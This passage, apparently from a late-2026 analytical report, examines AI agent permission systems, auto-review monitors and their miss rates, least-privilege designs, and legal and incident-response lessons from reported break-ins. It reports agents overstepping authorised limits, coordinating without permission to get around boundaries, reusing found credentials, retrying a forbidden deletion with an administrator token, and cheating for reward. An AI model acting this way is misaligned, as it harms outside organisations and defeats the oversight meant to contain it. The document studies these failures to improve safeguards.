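| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 from real use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, of 52 from real use | 6.6% | 17% |

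The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use, but it also makes it miss more overeager actions. The often-quoted figure that auto mode catches about 83% of these actions comes from the 17% miss rate. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this test set, which may make the result look better than it would on new cases.

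In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes), the reviewing model took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. A broad goal makes it easy to treat a request for a result as permission to use a particular method.

The reviewer does much worse on deliberately vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left its scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the agents' changes were edits to project files, which the reviewer never checks, and agents often used such edits to get the effect of a command that wasn't available. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70% of those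 that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

That test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since. In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Adding the testers' judgement would have stopped only six more of the 1,053. But those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, so the 89% doesn't show that auto mode now handles vague requests well. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation of that result.

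*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes Codex's auto-review mode, in which the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. In a test on synthetic cases, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the mode changes only the reviewer and leaves the file and network limits the same. The sandbox has to be right already, because the reviewer won't see an action that the sandbox permits.

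### Computing permissions from the task

Another approach is to work out the permissions when the task arrives. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could rewrite a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can set the agent's access each time. The paper adds that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. This protection fails if the agent finds a credential elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did when they came across Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset.

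A person or a system still has to infer the permissions from the text. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that on AuthBench, a test of this skill, leading models withheld access that the task required and granted access that it didn't. Making such a model stricter would therefore reduce unnecessary access but also block more of the access that tasks require.

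An owner can find out by experiment which permissions a recurring job needs. *Aletheia* (2026) checks the permissions requested in a repository's written rules for agents. It removes a permission, has the agent repeat the task, and runs the project's tests on the result. If they still pass, the permission was probably unnecessary. The method depends on how well the tests detect fake solutions. If the agent passes them with a hard-coded answer, the permission will look unnecessary even though a real solution needs it.

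Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, control which tools the agent can see at each step. Every tool has a contract that lists what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. Their algorithm then works like this:

1. It looks for sequences of tools that lead from the present state to the goal.
2. It gives each sequence a score and chooses the lowest.
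3. It shows the agent the next tool in that sequence, but hides a risky tool until the required authorisation is on record.
4. It updates the state after the tool has run, and starts again.

The score is

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

where a low-risk tool adds 0 to the risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The owner sets λ according to how cautious the agent should be. Suppose one route takes two steps, one of them high-risk, and another takes four low-risk steps. The short route scores 2 + 4λ and the long one scores 4, so the algorithm prefers the long route whenever λ is above 0.5. Iyer and Babu use 2 by default.

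An agent that has to summarise an email, for example, never sees the tool that sends email. On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, the method removed all unauthorised access to high-risk tools, and agents could still finish tasks that properly required them. Seven commercial and open models showed the same pattern. The protection failed when a planted instruction could forge the authorisation.

This method suits email better than programming. Sending a message has predictable effects that a contract can list. A coding agent does much of its work through a shell, which can run almost any command, so a contract for the shell would have to list nearly everything a computer can do.

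Permissions can also be too broad when several agents share a task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test. One agent writes the repair and another runs the tests. A policy fitted to the whole task must allow edits, so the agent that runs the tests can make them too, and an instruction hidden in the project might lead it to do so. The paper's alternative is to give each agent its own permissions.

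### Labels and single-use approvals

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that neither the user nor the agent can change. This avoids guessing what each task needs. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that gives every agent, tool and database fixed labels and records in a graph how information has moved between them. Before each tool call, SEAgent compares the path in the graph with the rules, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. A rule might prevent anything read from a private mailbox from reaching a tool that posts in public.

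No attack succeeded against SEAgent on the benchmarks used, and agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. However, the threat model covers only agents that overstep because an outsider prompts them to. SEAgent's rules would also apply to an overeager agent, but these results don't show how many overeager actions they would stop. Many of those actions, such as deleting the wrong branch, involve no forbidden flow of information.

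*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) assumes instead that the agent itself is the adversary. The agent can submit a typed action, which is a form containing an operation from a fixed list, a full file path and any arguments. A policy program can then evaluate the action without interpreting a shell command. If the program allows the action, it issues an approval for the exact contents of the file that will run. A separate program checks that the contents haven't changed, runs the file and cancels the approval.

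Both precautions came from failures in testing. An early version approved only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. Another version let agents reuse an approval.

Across 313 test cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7% with the full system. Without the operating system's sandbox, 30.8% succeeded, so the approvals stopped most attacks and the sandbox stopped many of the rest. Jing also tested three models that were only told to seek approval before dangerous operations, and they still permitted 78% of those operations.

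The full system also blocked 11.1% of harmless tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should always report such false denials, along with delay and the burden on users, because preventing attacks isn't enough to make a system useful. Jing designed both the system and its benchmark, and the 7.7% figure is based partly on a model of how the sandbox would behave. A check of 66 cases on the real sandbox gave almost the same rate, but often differed on which attacks got through.

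### Permissions that expire

An agent that needs broad access for only a minute may keep it all day. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the agent should start with a small set of permissions and borrow others for a limited time, within bounds set by the owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use, so it can choose one that uses less or return a permission early.

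Prices rise with the power of the permission. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A multiplier also rises as the agent approaches a combination that the organisation forbids, such as holding private data, material from strangers and a connection to the outside all at once. If φ is the share of that combination the agent has already held during the session,

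multiplier = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent holds one of the three permissions and 3 when it holds two. The system refuses to grant the third, because the multiplier would become infinite. Returning a permission doesn't lower φ, because the agent may remember what it read.

Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the scheme. They point out that the earlier schemes it builds on relied on people wanting to conserve their budgets and avoid an audit, and an agent won't want these things unless its designer makes it. The time limits and the forbidden combinations would work even if the agent ignored the prices.

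### An agent told to upgrade the dependencies

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "upgrade the dependencies and get the tests passing". Dependencies are the outside libraries a program uses. The developer could give the agent their own access, or write a list of permissions for the task.

| | List for this task | Developer's full access |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the repository; write to the source code and the files that record library versions; tests and build settings are read-only | Write to every repository the developer can open |
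| Network | Download from the package registry through a proxy; read saved copies of documentation | Any destination |
| Credentials | A token, kept outside the sandbox, that can push to one new branch and expires with the session | A long-lived token that any command can read |
| Irreversible actions | None: no merging, publishing, deploying or deleting, and no changes to live databases | Anything the developer can do |

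The list resembles what companies already do. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes write access to named development folders, a set of expected network destinations, and approval for unfamiliar ones. Two entries need extra care. An agent that can read the repository can read any password left in it, so the developer should remove passwords first. And Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, warns that permissions that look harmless separately can be harmful together when one program writes what another reads. If the build server runs whatever is on the new branch and holds a credential for deploying software, an agent that can push to the branch can also deploy software. Builds of that branch should therefore run without the credential.

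The agent upgrades eleven libraries without trouble. The twelfth has renamed a function, and one test still calls it by the old name. The agent tries to edit the test, but the file is read-only.

If the refusal is final, the agent can leave the twelfth library at its old version and report why. The developer gets most of the upgrade and loses nothing, but will want this library upgraded too if the old version has a security flaw.

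The agent can instead send a request with the exact edit and the reason for it. The reviewer, a person or another model, sees that the edit changes the function's name but not the expected answer. The harness then applies that edit once, with an approval like Jing's, and the file stays read-only.

Write permission for the file would also have let the agent change the expected answer. Someone who has to approve the exact edit sees its content, so they can accept a genuine repair and reject a false one, whereas write permission allows both. But an upgrade that breaks 60 tests could produce 60 requests and bring back approval fatigue. The developer could then group the edits into one request and use a script to confirm that no expected answer has changed.

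Auto mode would have let the agent edit the test without review, because the file is inside the project and under version control. This is reasonable protection against loss, since the developer can undo the edit, but the edited test could still pass when the code is wrong.

An agent may also try to get around a refusal. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules with enforced ones for four coding agents. One agent, running on a DeepSeek model, tried a forbidden deletion seven times, using every credential it had, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The enforced check refused each attempt, and the agent admitted all this in its final message. Such behaviour was rare in the test, where the check refused something in only 5 of 90 steps.

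Now suppose, with invented figures, that the agent takes 10,000 actions over a year of upgrades and that 20 of them are overeager. A reviewer that catches 83% stops about 17 and lets about 3 through. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it stops all 20 is

0.83^20 ≈ 2%

At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions, so most of its refusals are mistakes, and a refusal doesn't prove that the agent misbehaved. The agent's permissions determine what the three missed actions can damage. With the permission list for this task, the agent can spoil an unmerged branch, or upload something if the proxy has a flaw. With the developer's full access, it could delete another team's work or a live database.

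### An accepted way to stop

Refusing an action is useful only if the agent can do something acceptable next. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, agents that failed because of the tighter policy mostly ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution, and seldom stopped early. Nobody had told them about the policy, so a blocked action looked like an ordinary fault. The experiment can't show how much a clear explanation would have helped.

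Anthropic's auto mode gives the agent the reason for a refusal and an instruction to look for a safer method rather than a way around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. In OpenAI's sample, the agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask after the other three.

An agent's question is of little use if nobody can say no, as in AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. When the right person is available, asking should work fairly well, because people mostly agree on when it is needed. Volunteers in *Task Success Is Not Enough* thought a question was necessary for 10 of the 13 tasks that the benchmark's designers had made ambiguous, and unnecessary for 40 of the other 48.

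The task should also say that an incomplete result is acceptable. The developer could write: "Upgrade what you can. If a library needs a change you aren't allowed to make, leave it and tell me which change." The agent can then finish the job honestly with eleven libraries upgraded. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems in January had no such option.

In training and testing, the scorer has to accept a report of failure as well. With 1 point gained for an undetected cheat and 1 lost for a detected one, as before, the grader has to catch half of all cheats if an honest report earns nothing. If a correct report earns half a point and the grader catches a share k of cheats, cheating pays only when

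1 − 2k > 0.5

so catching a quarter is enough.

Too large a reward for reporting that a task is impossible would teach agents to give up on hard tasks. The scorer can reduce this risk by rewarding only correct reports. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct report earns 0.5 points and a solution earns 1. If an agent thinks a task is 90% likely to be impossible and gives itself a 4% chance of solving it, reporting earns 0.45 points on average and carrying on honestly earns 0.04, so it should stop. If it thinks the task is 20% likely to be impossible and gives itself a 60% chance of solving it, reporting earns 0.1 and carrying on earns 0.6, so it should continue.

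To reward correct reports that a task is impossible, the developer needs some tasks that are known to be impossible. One way to create them is to take a solvable task and remove a permission it requires.

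## Who is responsible, and how the diagnosis decides it

One party may write an agent's permission list, another train its model, and a third build the network it runs on. If the agent breaks into an outsider's systems, each can blame the others. People who blame the environment hold whoever configured it responsible, and people who blame the model hold its developer responsible. People who blame the agent's reach hold whoever granted it access responsible for what it did with that access, regardless of what triggered the behavior.

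Finding one party at fault doesn't clear the others. A breach requires several causes at once, so several parties may each have been able to prevent all of the damage.

### The parties to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI trained the research model, built the sandboxes, wrote the instructions and ran the test without an outside testing firm. All three views therefore place responsibility on OpenAI first, though on different staff: the engineers who run its network, the researchers who train its models, or whoever decided that the sandboxes could use a package server. The views differ more about the responsibility of parties outside OpenAI.

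| Party | Duty if the environment was at fault | Duty if the model was at fault | Duty on the reach view |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Secure the network and act on alerts | Train agents that respect a limit they have understood | Give untrusted code no service that can reach the internet |
| JFrog, maker of the package server | Fix flaws it knows about | None | Let customers switch off functions they don't need |
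| Owners of exposed credentials | Revoke them | None | Give each credential few permissions |
| Hugging Face | Fix flaws in its own software | None | Limit what an intruder can reach from one server |

JFrog had little chance to help. OpenAI told it about one flaw on 6 July, and two days later agents were reaching the internet through another flaw that nobody had reported.

The agents used keys to 14 Hugging Face accounts and a leaked credential for an account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", where they kept stolen material and attack files from 9 to 13 July. The owners of these credentials had been careless, as had the Modal customer whose sandbox the agents took over. These people should have anticipated theft, but they had no part in OpenAI's test and no way to make it safer.

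Blaming only the environment gives the victims part of the work of preventing another intrusion. Advising them to do that work is reasonable, since the next intruder may be a criminal, but it is a poor way to decide who is responsible for what happened in July.

### Anthropic, Irregular and a company with the wrong name

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked and entered a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic supplied the model, without its hacking filters, and Irregular supplied the environment. The connection was open, so flawed network software was not to blame. The real company had also left its credentials where the agent could find them.

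If the environment was at fault, Irregular is the most responsible, because its engineers missed the real domain. But Anthropic's prompt set no scope and wrongly told the model that it was offline. If the problem was how much the model could reach, both companies granted that access. Irregular left the connection open, and Anthropic put an unfiltered model on a network it had not checked. Either company could have discovered the open connection by trying to contact an outside address before the run.

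Suppose each company checks the network independently and misses an open connection one time in ten. Both then miss it one time in 100. If each assumes the other has checked, neither checks, and they miss it every time.

Anthropic's changes respond to both diagnoses. Asking outside testers for clearer instructions addresses the test setup. The extra alignment exercises in training and the new test with no permitted solution would make little sense if only the network had failed.

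Irregular blames a single scenario, so by its own account it only has to correct that scenario. Its customers have reason to ask for more, because a mistake by one testing firm can affect several rival laboratories at once.

### Developers, deployers and cloud platforms

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) address this kind of division in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities that came out of a meeting in Singapore in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. A companion report on agents spreads responsibility across developers, deployers (the organisations that put an agent to work), cloud platforms and the open-source projects that agents depend on. It sets out ten principles in three stages:

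| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, resilience to attack, stability when agents interact |
| Operation and monitoring | Assurance while running, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight |

When a company buys an agent and runs it on rented machines, the developer has to build the agent so that people can interrupt it and read its records. The company decides what the agent may access and who monitors it. The cloud platform has to keep one customer's agent separate from another's and help investigators trace an action to the agent that took it.

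Ziv Karliner of Pillar Security, writing in SC Media, gives an example of what the deployer is responsible for. An agent that reconciles invoices may read financial records and propose corrections, but changing a supplier's bank details should need separate authorisation, even if the agent concludes that the change would resolve a discrepancy. He also wants each company to make someone responsible for responding to alerts.

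Shared responsibility explains less about what happened in July, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and platform operator, and had nobody to share most of the duties with. It fits Irregular's tests better, but there sharing responsibility contributed to the problem. Bengio and colleagues themselves think that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them.

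### Why nobody stopped the run in June

In its first statement, in July, OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident. By late August, it was also describing a failure of alignment, along with missing safeguards and weak escalation. The difference matters because companies use the label on an event to decide which team to inform.

The warnings had reached different people. One team saw the message board in late May, and so did the staff who handled the alert of 27 June. The leaders who dealt with the server's failure in July did not know about the board and treated the problem as a compromised server.

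In June, a security responder could reasonably ask whether an attacker had got in, but OpenAI had no clear rule about who should decide whether agents that organise themselves to get around a limit should keep running. OpenAI now says that such behaviour doesn't always fit its old categories of safety incident and security incident, and that responders may need specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training.

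IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) rightly emphasizes incident response, because OpenAI had a warning 14 days before the first theft from Hugging Face but no rule requiring a decision in response. OpenAI says its present system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding, but not on these tests. A monitor would have been useful, but it would have given OpenAI less notice than the warning it already had.

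### Thirty minutes to decide

The August plan includes such a rule. OpenAI's monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If those staff can't confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The two periods add up to about an hour. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to spread from one Hugging Face server to several clusters, so a pause within an hour would have prevented most of the spread.

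OpenAI is also defining the events that require escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and attacks on another organisation's defences. It plans to specify which teams must take part and who has the authority to stop a run, isolate a system, notify the people affected and approve a restart. The published plan does not specify which post holds each of these powers.

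The biggest change is that the staff must now justify letting the run continue, whereas in June they had to justify stopping it. Unauthorised coordination alone now triggers a pause, so under the new rule the June alert should have led to one.

But a hacking test produces scans and break-ins even when it goes well, so a responder can decide that the agents are only doing their assignment and call a true alert false. The rule works only if "false" means that the agents stayed within their limits. The rule failed in a simpler way on 20 September, when staff took two and a half hours to stop a run. OpenAI is working on tools to end a test when nobody answers a page.

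OpenAI reviews these changes internally, through a group of its safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. IANS says its advisers think the August report leaves open what standards and governance the whole industry should adopt.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found another break-in when it searched its old records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

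The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. The prime minister's office learned of it 92 days later.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody, as far as the records show |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI, and then Services Australia, which runs the portal |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have known somewhat earlier, so it waited at least 29 days before emailing Services Australia. It used an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public, and described a "security vulnerability". Staff found the email about 35 hours later, in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact low, and took the portal offline that evening.

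Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October why the company had emailed news of the breach to a queue for software bugs. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. They had diagnosed a server fault and reported it as one, but an agent that attacks a government website when its search fails is also a matter for ministers.

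Services Australia classified the problem in much the same way. On 19 September an adviser in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. It had not, because its staff had been focused on the cyber incident. The minister's staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Victims can have reasons to keep an incident quiet, so a reporting law shouldn't depend on them choosing to disclose it.

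Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, but that it now notifies the people affected even when it understands only part of what happened. It told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents and was spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

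Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. They probably should, but they can't be the main safeguard against break-ins they don't notice.

In October the Australian government was considering whether to make reporting of AI-related cyber incidents mandatory and whether the breach had broken Australian law. OpenAI said it would welcome mandatory reporting. By December the government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

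### The American investigations

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August. Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* reports that he wants OpenAI's safety protocols, records of the models' behaviour and an account of the damage. Earlier that month, Alabama and 14 other states had written to the company, telling it to stop the tests that led to the break-in until it could show it could run them in a controlled way, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026).

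The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in mid-October the agency sent both companies formal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. The agency also intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that other companies would receive demands later.

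A U.S. senator wrote to Meta in August about the company's own incident. SC Media cites a Reuters report that OpenAI told lawmakers it was developing ways to shut agents down automatically. As of early December, none of these inquiries appears to have produced a public finding against a company.

Alabama and the FTC are relying on consumer protection law, which fits these events poorly. Hugging Face was not a consumer of the research model, and OpenAI says the break-in did not affect its customers' data. The investigators will probably need to show that a company misled the public about its safeguards, or that its carelessness put consumers at risk.

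### Liability when nobody meant to break in

Hacking laws mostly apply to people who hack knowingly. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher rather than a lawyer, makes the same point in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, saying that hacking a website is an offence only if it is done knowingly.

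Many agents wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, but an agent is not a person a court can convict. A company's intent normally comes from its employees, and nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. Letting the test continue after the June alert looks more like carelessness than intent.

Negligence law is a better fit because it doesn't require intent. In a well-known American test, a precaution was due if its burden B was smaller than the probability P of harm times the size L of the loss:

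B < P × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that pausing the June run would have cost US$1 million and a serious break-in would have cost its victims US$100 million. If the chance of such a break-in was 2%, the expected loss was US$2 million, and the company should have paused. If the chance was 0.1%, the expected loss was US$100,000, and carrying on was reasonable.

The diagnosis affects the legal answer because it changes the estimate of P, the probability of harm. Responders who diagnosed a faulty server would have put P much lower than anyone who believed agents were organising to get out. A court would ask what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have thought, given that its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May.

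*OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, relays a *New York Times* report on internal emails in which two employees warned OpenAI's executives that staff were not monitoring safety tests closely enough. According to the report, the executives told them to move the tests along as fast as possible so that models could come out on time. If the warnings came before July, OpenAI would find it much harder to call the danger unforeseeable.

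Hugging Face would still have to prove a loss that courts compensate, and many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm. Courts can also award less when the victim was careless, so exposed credentials and weak passwords could reduce what Hugging Face recovers.

Product liability, under which sellers are liable for defective goods, has little to do with the July case because OpenAI never sold the research model. It may matter more when a customer's agent breaks into someone else's systems. The customer would blame the model, and the developer would blame the permissions the customer had granted.

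According to The News International, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested a simpler rule, that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm from a resulting hack. Under this rule, Hugging Face would not need to prove that OpenAI had been careless. The rule is less clear for Irregular's tests, where the developer supplied the model and the testing firm designed the scenario. If both were liable, both would have a reason to check the connection.

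### "Misconfiguration" and "rogue AI" as excuses

Critics suspect that developers say "misconfiguration" to avoid talking about their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI thinks its problem is "mostly prosaic". He also objects that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of the employees' reasoning.

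The charge is only partly fair to OpenAI. In August the company attributed the break-in to four kinds of misalignment: cheating for reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It also stopped using the model. And a company that blames a "misconfiguration" of a network it configured itself is admitting fault. The word works as an excuse mainly when someone else did the configuring, so it is more suspect when used by Meta, which blamed its evaluator, and by Anthropic in its first account.

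The opposite criticism is that calling the AI "rogue" excuses the people who ran the test. Governance Intelligence quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." He is right, and running these tests without reasoning monitors was also a human decision. OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters, but without them it had more reason to watch the models closely.

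Cools goes too far when he adds that the AI followed specific instructions. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified vulnerability, but they did not. An operator can be at fault for removing safeguards even when the model disobeys instructions.

The phrase "rogue AI" does not always protect the operator. Marshall used it when he subpoenaed OpenAI, and in the same statement accused the company of acting without reasonable controls. Similarly, the common law has long held that someone who keeps a wild animal is generally liable for the harm it does, however careful they were, because they chose to keep something dangerous. If OpenAI argued that its agents were beyond anyone's control, it would have to explain why its staff let them keep running after 27 June.
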